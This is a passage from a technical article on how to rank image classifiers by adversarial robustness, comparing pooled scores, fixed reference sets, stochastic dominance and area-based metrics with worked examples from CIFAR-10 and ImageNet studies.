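Benchmarks often include an undefended model to show how much the defences achieve. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, the Baseline has a large influence on the assumed viewers. The mean of the attack success curves is the assumed detection rate, that is, the share of viewers who would notice an alteration of a given size:

| Compared set | Assumed detection rate at 2/255 | Assumed detection rate at 8/255 |
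|---|---|---|
| All four models | 30% | 56% |
| Without the Baseline | 16% | 41% |

At 8/255, attacks succeed on 100% of images for the Baseline and on 48%, 42% and 33% for the other three networks. Dropping the Baseline cuts the assumed detection rate from 56% to 41%, even though the images and their potential viewers are the same. It would also raise the average score of the three robust networks from 0.40 to roughly 0.5. Scores from two publications are therefore not comparable unless both used the same set of networks.

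Such changes would not affect which of the four ranks best and which ranks worst if their curves are as well separated as they look in Klemenc and Trittenbach's plot. The middle two are more likely to swap places, because Rice-Overfit scores 0.43 and Engstrom-Robust 0.44, and their curves cross. Attacks succeed less often on Engstrom-Robust at 2/255 (16% against 20%) and less often on Rice-Overfit at 8/255. About 70% of the Baseline's perturbation sizes are 2/255 or smaller. If attacks also succeed less often on Engstrom-Robust below 2/255, each undefended network added to the comparison would tend to narrow Rice-Overfit's lead, and enough of them could reverse it. The published figures are too coarse to work out how many.

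### Why pairwise comparison is not a simple cure

One response is to compare models only in pairs, so that C does not affect the order of A and B. Benavoli and colleagues recommend significance tests that use only the two models being compared. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a matrix of pairwise results, which stay the same whatever other models a study includes.

Pairwise results are stable, but they do not always add up to a ranking. Brunner and colleagues illustrate this in their 2018 paper with three unusual dice. Read as smallest found perturbations on six images, in units of 1/255, the numbers on the dice describe three models:

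| Model | Smallest found perturbations |
|---|---|
| K | 9, 16, 17, 20, 21, 22 |
| L | 13, 14, 15, 18, 19, 26 |
| M | 10, 11, 12, 23, 24, 25 |

A random size from K is larger than a random size from L in 21 of 36 pairings, or 7/12. L is ahead of M by the same proportion, and M is ahead of K, so each model does worse than one of the other two. Such a cycle requires curves that cross. The dice show that a pairwise method has to allow for cycles, but they are contrived and do not show that real classifiers form them.

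Comparing every model with one common reference removes the cycle, because each model then has a single number and numbers can always be put in order. This is why Kruskal and Wallis's approach and the pooled score use a pooled reference. The order then depends on the reference. Here K, L and M tie if each enters once, but the tie breaks as soon as some enter more often than others. Two of the weightings that Brunner and colleagues examined correspond to leaderboards with 12 entries, some of them copies. Counting ties as half, the pooled scores are:

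| Entries | K | L | M | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of K, 1 of L, 3 of M | 0.514 | 0.535 | 0.451 | M |
| 3 of K, 8 of L, 1 of M | 0.451 | 0.514 | 0.535 | K |

M goes from best to worst even though none of the three models changes. By the same logic, L would rank first on a leaderboard with many copies of M.

In statistics, this problem usually arises from unequal sample sizes. If researchers pool all observations, larger groups have more weight in the reference. In an example from Brunner and colleagues' 2016 paper, three groups have 20, 10 and 5 observations. The middle group's relative effect is 0.388, but it rises to 0.612 if the first and third groups swap sample sizes. They propose giving each group equal weight. Klemenc and Trittenbach's average detection function already weights the models equally because it averages their curves, so testing one model on more images would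 not give it more influence.

Weighting groups equally does not help when researchers can choose how to define the groups. *Pseudo-Ranks* (Zimmermann, Brunner and colleagues, 2022) shows that the equally weighted method can also behave counterintuitively when researchers split a group. Entering two versions of the same network on a leaderboard as separate models is such a split, because that network then counts twice among the assumed viewers.

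### A fixed reference set

The most direct remedy is to choose a set of reference models once, publish the smallest perturbations found for them, and score every other model against this list. The formula is still P(D < T), but T comes from the published list. Adding a model then no longer changes the other models' scores, research groups can compare their results, and the ranking cannot contain cycles. This approach follows the idea behind ridits and meets Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues' requirement that the measure used to order programs not depend on which others are present.

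A fixed reference also allows scores to show progress. Suppose the eight sizes of A and B are the reference, and a developer improves A so that it withstands twice as much on every image, with sizes of 2, 8, 16 and 18. Its score falls from 13/32 (0.406) to 8/32 (0.25). Scores no longer have to average one half, so the scores of a whole generation of models can improve together.

The publisher should freeze the reference perturbation sizes as well as the list of models. Suppose a new attack halves every smallest found perturbation of A and B. If the publisher runs it on the reference models too, A's score stays at 0.406, although A has become easier to fool. In effect, the assumed viewers have become twice as sensitive because the attack improved. With the old sizes frozen, A's score rises to 25/32, or 0.78, which correctly reflects the increased danger. The publisher then needs to run the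 new attack on every leaderboard model but doesn't need to rerun the reference.

A frozen reference becomes outdated. Once models withstand more than 9/255 on every image, they all score zero against the eight sizes of A and B, and the publisher has to issue a new reference and recalculate the old scores.

A stable reference can still be the wrong one. If the publisher chooses models A and B as the reference, A will always rank ahead of B, but if the reference also includes C, B will always rank ahead of A. Konietschke and colleagues caution that the equally weighted average is not guaranteed in general to be the best reference distribution. For adversarial risk, the right reference would be the distribution of human detection thresholds, so even a rough measurement of those thresholds would be a better basis for choosing a reference than convenience.

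### Leaving each model out

Operators who keep the compared models as their own reference can at least show how much depends on each one. They recalculate the scores with one model missing at a time, which requires no new attacks. For the example with A, B and C, the results are:

| Model left out | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.708 | B, A, C |
| A | – | 0.188 | 0.688 | B, C |
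| B | 0.313 | – | 0.563 | A, C |
| C | 0.406 | 0.469 | – | A, B |

The last row shows that B ranks above A only when C is included. C ranks last whichever other model is present. The scores change in every row, so only the order is worth comparing between rows.

Excluding each model only from its own reference, so that A is compared with B and C, B with A and C, and so on, would not achieve this. It removes the six pairings of each model with itself and leaves B ahead of A, with 9 out of 32 against A's 11.

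Publishing the full table of pairwise counts would be better still, because anyone could then calculate the scores for whichever subset of models they consider relevant. The table has 16 entries for four models and 14,400 for a leaderboard of 120, which is still a small file. It would also help with near-copies, which a test that removes one model at a time can miss. If a leaderboard contains five similar undefended networks, removing one barely changes the assumed viewers, so the operator has to remove all five to see their influence.

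Even if the order stays the same after every such removal, adding a new model can change it. If the attack success curves of two models cross, adding enough models with perturbation sizes in the right range can put either one ahead.

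## When the ranking is the same for every detector

An operator can sometimes rank two models without knowing anything about the viewers. Model A dominates model B if A's attack success curve lies at or below B's at every size. A's probability of damage is then no higher than B's for any detection function that never increases with size. If the curves cross, which model is safer depends on the detection function.

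### The proof

Any falling detection function describes a distribution of thresholds T, and the probability of damage is the average height of the attack success curve just below T. For two models, this gives

damage for B − damage for A = average over T of (B's curve − A's curve), with both curves read just below T.

If A dominates B, the difference in brackets is zero or positive at every threshold, so its average cannot be negative. The average is positive if some viewers have thresholds at which the curves differ. This holds however common each threshold is, so it covers a sharp cut-off, an S-shaped curve, and a curve that stays above zero because of lapses of attention.

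Suppose A's curve is lower at one size and B's is lower at another. Attack success curves are flat between their steps, so each order also holds for a short distance above that size. A is therefore safer if every viewer's threshold is just above the first size, and B is safer if every threshold is just above the second. A fixed perturbation budget is a detector with the same threshold for every viewer, so if two models rank differently under two budgets, their curves cross.

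If both models are tested on the same number of images, an operator can check for dominance by sorting each model's smallest found perturbations by size. Model A dominates model B if every size in A's list is at least as large as the size at the same position in B's list.

The result still requires both models to share one detection function. Suppose every attack on A needs a change of 5/255 and every attack on B needs 4/255, so A dominates B. A is nonetheless more dangerous if the attacks on it produce a less conspicuous pattern and people overlook 60% of them, but only 40% of the attacks on B.

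Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare gambles. One gamble dominates another if, for every sum of money, it offers at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more. Anyone who prefers more money to less then has no reason to choose the other gamble, however they feel about risk. For classifiers, the smallest found perturbation corresponds to the prize, and the chance that a viewer notices it to the prize's value to the gambler. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, researchers used the idea in various forms as early as 1932, but its development in economics dates from 1969 and 1970. An early source is Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969).

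### Two models with crossing curves

Models A and B from the earlier example have smallest found perturbations of 1, 4, 8 and 9 and of 3, 5, 6 and 7, in units of 1/255. B's sizes are larger in the first two places of the sorted lists and A's are larger in the last two, so neither model dominates. The probability of damage for a viewer with a given threshold is:

| Threshold | Damage for A | Damage for B | Safer model |
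|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1, up to 3 | 25% | 0% | B, by 25 points |
| Above 3, up to 4 | 25% | 25% | Equal |
| Above 4, up to 5 | 50% | 25% | B, by 25 points |
| Above 5, up to 6 | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| Above 6, up to 7 | 50% | 75% | A, by 25 points |
| Above 7, up to 8 | 50% | 100% | A, by 50 points |
| Above 8, up to 9 | 75% | 100% | A, by 25 points |

At thresholds of 1 or less, both figures are 0%, and above 9, both are 100%. B is safer by 25 points if everyone has a threshold of 2, but A is safer by 50 points if everyone has a threshold of 8.

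Less extreme detectors can also rank A and B differently. With a logistic detection function that has a spread s of 0.5 and a median threshold of 2, the probability of damage is 22% for A and 3% for B. If the median is 8 instead, the probability is 65% for A and 97% for B.

The same table gives the pooled scores of A and B. The average detection function puts one eighth of the thresholds at each of the eight sizes in the combined list. B is ahead by 25 points at thresholds of 3 and 5. A is ahead by 25 points at 7 and 9 and by 50 at 8, and the models are equal at 1, 4 and 6. Across the eight sizes, A's lead averages 6.25 points, which is the difference between its pooled score of 0.469 and B's 0.406. A ranks first only because enough of the assumed thresholds are large.

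The table also shows that choosing A when B is safer adds at most 25 points to the probability of damage, while choosing B when A is safer can add 50. This may be a reason to choose A when nothing is known about the viewers, but it is not evidence that A is safer.

### When the operator knows a range of thresholds

An operator usually knows something about which changes people notice. For example, a small trial might suggest that everyone overlooks changes below 6/255 and notices changes of 9/255 or more. All thresholds then lie between 6/255 and 9/255, where A's curve is never above B's. A is therefore at least as safe as B whatever the shape of the detection function in that range, and the two are equally safe only if every threshold is exactly 6/255.

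Some thresholds can fall outside the range without changing this result. A is ahead by at least 25 points at thresholds above 6 and up to 9, and B is never ahead by more than 25 points at any other threshold. A is therefore safer whenever more than half of all viewings have thresholds above 6 and up to 9, even if the operator knows nothing about the rest.

Poverty researchers have a similar problem, because they count the share of people whose income falls below a poverty line, and people disagree about where to draw it. *On the Measurement of Poverty* (Atkinson, 1987) gives a formal condition under which one year has no more poverty than another, which is that its share is no higher at any line within the range under discussion. For the United States, Atkinson used lines from half the official standard (in most years) up to one and a half times it. Between 1979 and 1982, the share rose at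 every line in this range. The order of 1974 and 1979, however, was different for lines below the official standard than for lines above it.

Atkinson points out that such a comparison can show the direction of a change without showing its size. Likewise, an operator who knows only that thresholds lie between 6 and 9 can tell that A is at least as safe as B, but the probability of damage could be anywhere from 50% to 75% for A and from 50% to 100% for B.

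### A weaker test that detectors seldom justify

When first-order stochastic dominance cannot rank two classifiers, second-order stochastic dominance, which economists use to compare gambles, may still rank them. It compares the areas under the two attack success curves from zero up to each size. If one model's area is never larger than the other's, its probability of damage is no higher for any detection function that falls most steeply at the start and then levels off.

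To see why, suppose all thresholds between zero and some size t are equally common. The probability of damage is then the average height of the curve up to t, which is the area divided by t. If the detection function falls most steeply at the start, larger thresholds are rarer. Any such distribution is a mixture of evenly spread thresholds with different upper limits t. A model with the smaller area up to every t does at least as well on each part of the mixture, and therefore on the whole.

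The test can rank more pairs because it assumes more. Atkinson could not rank 1974 and 1979 by the number of poor people for all poverty lines near the official one. But he could rank them by the poverty deficit, which also counts how far below the line each poor person falls and corresponds to the area under the curve. The deficit increased for a range of lines near the official one. Someone who cares about the depth of poverty has a good reason to use this measure.

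For detection, the test requires the smallest thresholds to be the most common. S-shaped detection functions do not meet this requirement. They stay nearly level at first, because hardly anyone notices a tiny change, and fall most steeply around the median threshold, where thresholds are most common.

The test can therefore pick the wrong model. The earlier upload filter has smallest found perturbations of 1, 3, 6 and infinity, and the more even one has 4, 4, 4 and infinity. The even filter has the smaller area up to every size above 1, so the test ranks it as safer. This is correct if the chance of overlooking a change halves with each extra 1/255, because the even filter's probability of damage is then 5%, against 16% for the other. But if that chance follows an S-shaped function with median 5 and spread 0.5, the even filter's probability of damage is 66%, against 53% for the other. So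 an operator should use the second-order test only with evidence that people's detection function has the required shape.

### The four CIFAR-10 networks

In the experiment by Klemenc and Trittenbach, Carmon-Semi has the lowest attack success at all perturbation sizes, according to their reading of the plotted curves. It would therefore rank first under any falling detection function, not just the average one, as long as all four networks shared that function.

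The figures for Carmon-Semi and Rice-Overfit contain one small exception. The smallest perturbation that fools Carmon-Semi is 0.00095 (about 0.24/255), and the smallest that fools Rice-Overfit is 0.00119 (about 0.30/255). Between these sizes, attacks fool Carmon-Semi on at least one of the 200 images and Rice-Overfit on none. This could matter only to viewers who notice changes of less than a third of one colour step, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store.

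The curves could cross again near zero if images that a network mislabels without an attack were recorded as having a minimum size of zero. The experiment apparently did not record them this way, since all the published minimum sizes are above zero. If it had, the Baseline's curve could start below Carmon-Semi's, because undefended networks usually label unaltered images more accurately than robust ones do. The Baseline would then be safer against viewers who notice almost every change.

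Rice-Overfit and Engstrom-Robust switch order at perturbation sizes that matter more. Suppose there are only two kinds of viewer, one with a threshold just above 2/255 and the other just above 8/255. By the attack success rates given earlier, Engstrom-Robust is 4 points safer with the first kind and Rice-Overfit is 6 points safer with the second. Rice-Overfit is therefore safer overall if more than 40% of viewings involve the second kind.

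Klemenc and Trittenbach rank Rice-Overfit second because its curve is lower on "most of the perturbation spectrum", and its slightly lower pooled score is consistent with that ranking. But the width of a range doesn't determine how many viewers have thresholds in it. If most thresholds lie in the narrower range where Engstrom-Robust is ahead, Engstrom-Robust is safer. Klemenc and Trittenbach also criticise fixed budgets because 2/255 and 8/255 give opposite orders for these two networks. The reversal is useful because it shows that the order depends on viewers' thresholds. The pooled score hides this by assuming a particular distribution of thresholds.

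### Why a few budgets cannot prove dominance

Risse and colleagues compared five versions of a small network on the CIFAR-10 test images. One had standard training, and another had adversarial training, in which developers fit the network to attacked images. A third used a robust loss, which penalises errors that could occur anywhere within the budget. The last two used margin training, which pushes the boundary between classes away from the training images. One of these combined it with adversarial training, and the other, called universal, applied it under several metrics at once. The share of images on which each version failed was:

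| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin and adversarial | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Universal margin | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Five models form ten pairs, and six of these keep the same order at all three budgets. Standard training is worse than each of the four alternatives, which accounts for four of the six. Universal margin training is also worse than the robust loss and than combined margin and adversarial training.

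The other four pairs change order. Adversarial training is best at 1/255 but falls behind the robust loss and the combined method at 4/255, and behind universal margin training at 8/255. The robust loss and the combined method also swap places between 1/255 and 4/255. Two of these reversals depend on a one-point difference between rounded percentages at one of the budgets (43% against 42%, and 92% against 91%), so a slightly stronger attack might remove them.

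The six stable pairs could still switch order at budgets between those measured. Between 1/255 and 4/255, the failure rate of the combined method rises from 42% to 63%, and that of universal margin training rises from 54% to 74%. If the combined method's whole increase came before 2/255 and universal margin training's came after it, the combined method would fail on more images at 2/255, 63% against 54%, with the three measured values unchanged.

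A few measured points can sometimes settle the ranking over part of the range, because attack success never falls as perturbation size increases. The classifier trained with the robust loss fails on 57% of images at 4/255, which is less than the 60% for standard training at 1/255, so its curve must be lower everywhere between these sizes. The same is true between 4/255 and 8/255, because the robust loss reaches only 73% at 8/255 and standard training is already at 99% at 4/255. This is the only one of the six pairs that the table settles from 1/255 to 8/255, and the table doesn't settle the pair's ranking below 1/255.

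Risse and colleagues also prove that testing more budgets cannot solve the problem in general. For any two finite lists of budgets that share no budget, they construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. The theorem requires the lists to be finite, although their main text omits the word "finite".

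The construction uses points on a line, with one class far to the left and the other far to the right. Both classifiers separate the classes perfectly, but the left classifier's boundary is close to the left-hand points and the right classifier's is close to the right-hand points. Small perturbations can therefore fool each classifier only on the points near its own boundary, so each curve can be shaped without affecting the other.

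Suppose we want the right classifier to be better at budgets of 1 and 3, and the left classifier to be better at 2 and 4. Nine points are enough, with five at distances of 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5 from the left boundary and four at distances of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 from the right boundary.

| Budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier fails on | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
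| Right classifier fails on | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

After its first point, each classifier loses two at a time, so the curves keep overtaking each other. More points extend the pattern to longer lists. (The printed proof swaps the names of the two classifiers and contains a wrong index, but the construction works once these are corrected.)

The theorem uses artificial data to show that the curves can cross many times, but it does not show that real curves often do. Many crossings are not a problem for an operator who has recorded the smallest perturbation found for every image, because the sorted lists determine both curves at every size. The difficulty arises when publications report only a few budgets.

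Dominance can also disappear when the metric changes. Risse and colleagues give an example with two linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight boundary. One dominates the other under L-infinity, but their curves cross under L2. An operator should therefore recheck dominance under every metric that could plausibly match human perception.

### How much rankings move in practice

The most extensive recent evidence comes from Scionis and colleagues, who ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences at ten perturbation sizes in July 2026. They used AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the ten sizes. Under L-infinity, all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

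Not all of these rank changes matter in practice. Models with nearly equal robust accuracy can swap ranks because of a few images, and some of the tested perturbation sizes may be far from any human threshold. But reversals can also be large. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network withstands AutoAttack on 71.1% of images and another on 58.9%, yet the second is more robust at larger perturbation sizes.

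Scionis and colleagues do not count how many pairs of curves cross. They show this L2 pair and one L-infinity pair on ImageNet, which they describe as the only L-infinity crossing they observed beyond the standard budget. Their published figures nevertheless imply a minimum number of crossings at any size. They report each model's robust accuracy at the standard budget and also the relative area under its whole robust accuracy curve, which they call the Defense Optimality Index. If one model has the higher accuracy at the standard budget but the smaller area, its curve must be lower than the other's somewhere else. Applying this test to every pair, and adding the ImageNet crossing that it misses, gives these minimums:

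| Images and metric | Pairs of models | Pairs that cross |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 190 | At least 28 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 190 | At least 4 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 45 | At least 2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 45 | At least 5 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the test compares accuracy at only one size with the total area. The high figure for CIFAR-10 under L2 partly reflects the choice of models. Of the 28 pairs, 19 include one of two networks trained against L1 perturbations or against a mixture of L1, L2 and L-infinity. L1 is the size of a perturbation found by adding up all the changes. Crossings may be less common on a leaderboard where all developers train for the same metric.

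Clear cases of dominance also occur. Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity and find that one is more robust at every perturbation size, even though they attacked it with three times as many queries. More attacks on the weaker network could only lower its robust accuracy, so a tester can reject it early and save two thirds of the computation. Under L2, however, the two networks' accuracy curves cross. The network that dominates under L-infinity has higher accuracy at the standard perturbation budget, 62.7% against 58.9%, but a smaller area under its curve.

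### Ranking with and without an assumed detector

An operator should test for dominance before choosing a detector. The test requires no new attacks if the smallest perturbations found are already available. A leaderboard of 120 models has 7,140 pairs, which a computer can check quickly by comparing sorted lists. If the operator knows the range in which thresholds lie, they only need to compare the curves over that range. They should treat very small gaps as undecided, since the curves come from a limited number of images and attacks.

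The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others undecided. For the four networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment, Carmon-Semi comes first, the Baseline appears to come last, and the order of Rice-Overfit and Engstrom-Robust is undecided. A partial order cannot contain cycles, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, A also dominates C. It may leave many pairs undecided when curves often cross, but Atkinson defends such results in the study of poverty, arguing that "partial answers are better than no answers".

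For each open pair, the operator can report the sizes at which each model is ahead and by how much, so that readers who know something about the viewers can order the pair themselves. If a complete ranking is necessary, the operator can order the remaining pairs with the average detection function or another assumed detector. This will never reverse a pair that dominance has settled, because any such function also falls with size. The operator can then publish a single list that marks which places depend on the assumed detector.

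## What other robustness scores assume about detection

When two models' attack success curves cross, researchers usually rank the models by a single score. Most of these scores use no human data, and their inventors rarely mention viewers. But several equal the probability of damage for a particular mix of viewers, so anyone who ranks models by one of them makes an assumption about what people notice.

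The probability of damage is the average height of the attack success curve over the viewers' detection thresholds T. Robust accuracy is one minus attack success, so

1 − probability of damage = average robust accuracy over the distribution of T.

Any score that averages robust accuracy over perturbation sizes, with the same weights for every model, has an implied detector. The weight at each size is the share of viewings in which the detection threshold is that size. Equivalently, the score is the average, over all images, of the chance that a viewer notices the smallest adversarial perturbation found for each image.

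### Fixed budgets

Robust accuracy at a budget ε gives an image no credit if its smallest found perturbation is ε or less, and full credit if it is larger. The implied detection function is

Ψ(t) = 1 for t ≤ ε, and Ψ(t) = 0 for t > ε.

Robust accuracy at a fixed ε assumes that every viewer has the same detection threshold, just above ε, so choosing ε fully specifies the detector. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the score doesn't distinguish a model that withstands perturbations of 90/255 from one that withstands only 9/255, or a model that fails at 1/255 from one that first fails at 8/255.

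### The area under the accuracy curve

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes the Area Under the Accuracy Curve, which averages robust accuracy over all sizes from zero to an upper bound M:

area score = (1/M) × area under the robust accuracy curve from 0 to M.

All sizes up to M have equal weight, so the implied thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and M. The detection function is a straight line:

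Ψ(t) = 1 − t/M for t ≤ M, and Ψ(t) = 0 for t > M.

An image earns a credit of d/M if its smallest found perturbation d is below M, and full credit otherwise.

The user has to choose M, and that choice can decide the ranking. In units of 1/255, the smallest perturbations found for model A from the earlier examples are 1, 4, 8 and 9, and those for model B are 3, 5, 6 and 7. With M = 6, the area score is 71% for A and 83% for B. With M = 16, it is 34.4% for A and 32.8% for B. The scores are equal at M = 8, and A's is higher at every larger M.

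The same happens in the paper's own results. It reports area scores for a small CIFAR-10 network trained with its proposed defence at five settings of one parameter. For perturbations up to 16/255, a setting of 10 is best at 44.7%, and a setting of 1 is third at 44.3%. Up to 30/255, the setting of 1 is best at 29.7%, and the setting of 10 drops to third at 28.1%. These scores imply that average robust accuracy between 16/255 and 30/255 is 13.0% for the setting of 1 and 9.1% for the setting of 10, so the reversal comes entirely from perturbations larger than 16/255.

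The paper describes those perturbations as visible to people. Treated as a model of detection, the larger bound puts 47% of detection thresholds above the supposed limit of visibility. Even the smaller bound fits the paper's view poorly, because it implies that half of all viewers notice a change of 8/255, while the paper calls a change of 16/255 barely detectable. If people missed every change up to 16/255 and noticed every larger one, the matching score would be robust accuracy at a budget of 16/255.

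The paper justifies the average differently, by noting that attackers may use changes of a wide range of sizes. The formula is the same if T is the largest change an attacker will risk instead of the smallest change a viewer notices. An even spread of T is then an assumption about attackers, and the paper has no data on them either.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to compare networks that recognise objects with networks that recognise digits. Digits are easier, so the digit networks start with higher accuracy on unaltered images. To remove this head start, they divide the area score by the accuracy at the lower end of the range. If the range starts at zero, this is the clean accuracy:

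normalised area = area score ÷ clean accuracy.

An image that the model mislabels without an attack adds nothing to the area score. The division removes such images from the average, so the normalised area is one minus the probability of damage among images that the model labels correctly without an attack. The implied thresholds are still evenly spread, but each model is now scored on its own set of images.

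Normalising the area can reverse a ranking by risk. Suppose one filter has a clean accuracy of 95% and an area score of 57%, and another has 80% and 52%. The normalised areas are 0.60 and 0.65, so the second filter ranks higher, although its probability of damage is 48% against 43% for the first. The normalised area suits an operator who only wants to know how well a filter still recognises pictures under attack that it recognises when they are clean. However, a filter that recognises only a few easy pictures could score very well.

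The user chooses both ends of the range. Kunhardt and colleagues used 0 to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 76/255, because changes of that size make images hard for many undefended classifiers to label. As a model of human detection, this range would be far too wide for CIFAR-10, since it would imply that about 61% of viewers overlook changes larger than 30/255. Kunhardt and colleagues didn't need a realistic model of viewers because they were studying how the image set and the task affect robustness, not the risk of an unnoticed attack. They warn that the division misleads when comparing a two-class task with a ten-class task, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy on the first and 10% on the second.

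### Expected Viable Performance

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, start from an idea in cognitive science, where researchers had defined robustness as a system's expected functioning over the disturbances it may meet. They add that a classifier below some minimum accuracy τ is useless. A mail-sorting program that misreads more than 5% of addresses, for example, may cost more than the labour it saves. Their score is the area under the robust accuracy curve up to the size at which accuracy first falls below τ:

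Expected Viable Performance = area under the robust accuracy curve from 0 to D(τ).

The definition starts as an average over equally likely perturbation sizes, which resembles an even spread of detection thresholds, but its upper limit, D(τ), differs from model to model. With τ = 50%, the area runs to 8/255 for model A and 6/255 for model B, so no single detector gives both scores. A viewer with a threshold of 7/255 counts in A's score but not in B's, although B still withstands changes just below that size on one image in four.

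The order again depends on the user's choice:

| Minimum accuracy τ | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.5 | 5.25 | A |
| 50% | 5.25 | 5.0 | A |
| 60% | 3.25 | 4.5 | B |

McCoppin and colleagues found similar reversals among four versions of a CIFAR network under the L2 metric. With the minimum accuracy set above about 95%, the version with ordinary training scored highest. With it set between 85% and 95%, the version trained against small perturbations scored highest, and as the minimum was lowered further, the top score went to versions trained against progressively larger perturbations. For users who have no minimum in mind, they suggest one somewhat above the accuracy of guessing, such as 25% for ten classes.

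Expected Viable Performance never contradicts dominance. If one curve of robust accuracy is at least as high as another everywhere, it also stays above the minimum accuracy τ at least as long, so its area cannot be smaller. But τ is hard to apply to adversarial risk, because robust accuracy measures how a model performs when an attacker has altered every image, whereas an upload filter may receive one altered image among thousands. The filter can remain useful to its operator even if most of the attacks succeed.

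### The Defense Optimality Index

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index, a ranking that requires no perturbation budget. They run ensembles of attacks to search for the smallest perturbation that fools each model on each image. For each image, they keep the largest of these sizes across all the models. These values describe a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The hypothetical model's robust accuracy curve is the defence frontier.

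The index compares each model with this frontier:

Defense Optimality Index = area under the model's robust accuracy curve ÷ area under the defence frontier.

Both areas run from zero to the size at which the frontier reaches zero. A model scores 100% only if its curve coincides with the frontier.

Suppose models A and B faced the same four images, in the order of their sizes:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | Index |
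|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 | 88% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.25 | 84% |
| Frontier | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6.25 | 100% |

The means appear in the table because the areas equal them. An image with a smallest found perturbation of d stays correctly labelled up to size d, so with n images it adds a strip of height 1/n and length d to the area. The strips add up to the mean of the sizes. No strip is cut off, because the frontier reaches zero only at the largest size found for any image and model. If every attack succeeds, therefore,

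Defense Optimality Index = model's mean smallest perturbation ÷ frontier's mean.

The denominator is the same for all models, so the index ranks them by mean smallest perturbation. Adding models to the pool can therefore change the scores but not the ranking. If a third model withstood 10, 11, 12 and 13, the frontier's mean would rise to 11.5, and the index would fall to 48% for A and 46% for B, leaving A ahead. Scionis and colleagues list the index's dependence on the pool as a limitation and have published a fixed reference pool in response. The fixed pool keeps the percentages comparable, but the models would be ranked in the same order without it.

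The exception is a failed attack. It has infinite size, so the frontier never reaches zero and the user has to set an upper limit. The index then behaves like the area score, and its ranking of classifiers can depend on that limit.

Like the area score, the index implies that thresholds are spread evenly, here from zero to the end of the frontier. With only A and B, the frontier ends at 9/255, and their probabilities of damage are 39% and 42%. Adding the very robust third model would extend the range to 13/255 and raise these probabilities to 58% and 60%. The added thresholds are all larger than any change A or B can withstand, so they affect both models equally.

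### The index in practice

Scionis and colleagues used the index to rank their 30 defences, with 1,000 images for each model and metric. The top CIFAR-10 defences under L-infinity were:

| Network from | Index | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 87.7% | 66.7% |
| Cui | 83.8% | 67.9% |
| Wang | 83.7% | 67.8% |
| Pang | 81.7% | 62.6% |
| Xu | 79.5% | 64.7% |

Gowal's network ranks third at the standard budget of 8/255 and first on the index. If all attacks succeeded, its mean smallest perturbation is about 5% larger than that of Cui's network. It must therefore do better at some sizes other than 8/255, but this reduces risk only if some viewer has a detection threshold at those sizes.

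Such reversals are rare among the CIFAR-10 defences under L-infinity and more common under L2, as the earlier count of crossing curves indicates. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the network that ranks first at the standard budget ranks fourth on the index.

The choice of metric matters far more. Gowal's network, trained against L-infinity perturbations, ranks 16th of 20 under L2. The network that ranks first under L1 is third under L2 and 16th under L-infinity. The index removes the need to choose a budget, but an operator still has to decide which metric best matches what people notice.

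### Two ways of assuming a detector

The index and the pooled score both put A ahead of B, but they rest on different assumptions.

The index depends on the scale used for perturbation size. On a logarithmic scale, the average size becomes a geometric mean, which is about 4.1/255 for A and 5.0/255 for B, so B ranks higher. The scale also changes what it means to spread thresholds evenly. An even spread on the ordinary scale puts as many thresholds between 1/255 and 2/255 as between 8/255 and 9/255, while an even spread on the logarithmic scale puts as many between 1/255 and 2/255 as between 4/255 and 8/255, which makes sensitive viewers more common. With thresholds spread evenly on the logarithmic scale from 1/255 to 9/255, the probability of damage is 36% for A and 27% for B. The attack results give no reason to prefer either scale.

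This change of scale does not affect the pooled score, but adding the fragile model C reversed the score's ranking of A and B. Adding C would not change the index, because C is not the best model on any image and so does not move the frontier.

An operator who uses the index therefore has to justify the scale, while one who uses the pooled score has to justify the choice of models. The scale is easier to keep constant across publications, because everyone can agree to measure in steps of 1/255. But that agreement doesn't make it realistic to assume that thresholds are spread evenly along the scale.

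### Scores without a detector

The median smallest perturbation does not correspond to any detector. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used it to score models in a competition. The score took the smallest perturbation that the five best attacks found for each image, using a large fixed value when an attack failed. It used the median across images so that a few extreme ones would not sway the result.

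With any fixed detector, the probability of damage for a set of images is the average of the probabilities for its parts. A model that is safer on each half of a set must be safer on the whole. The median breaks this rule:

| | First three images | Median | Last three images | Median | Median of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1, 6, 6 | 6 | 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
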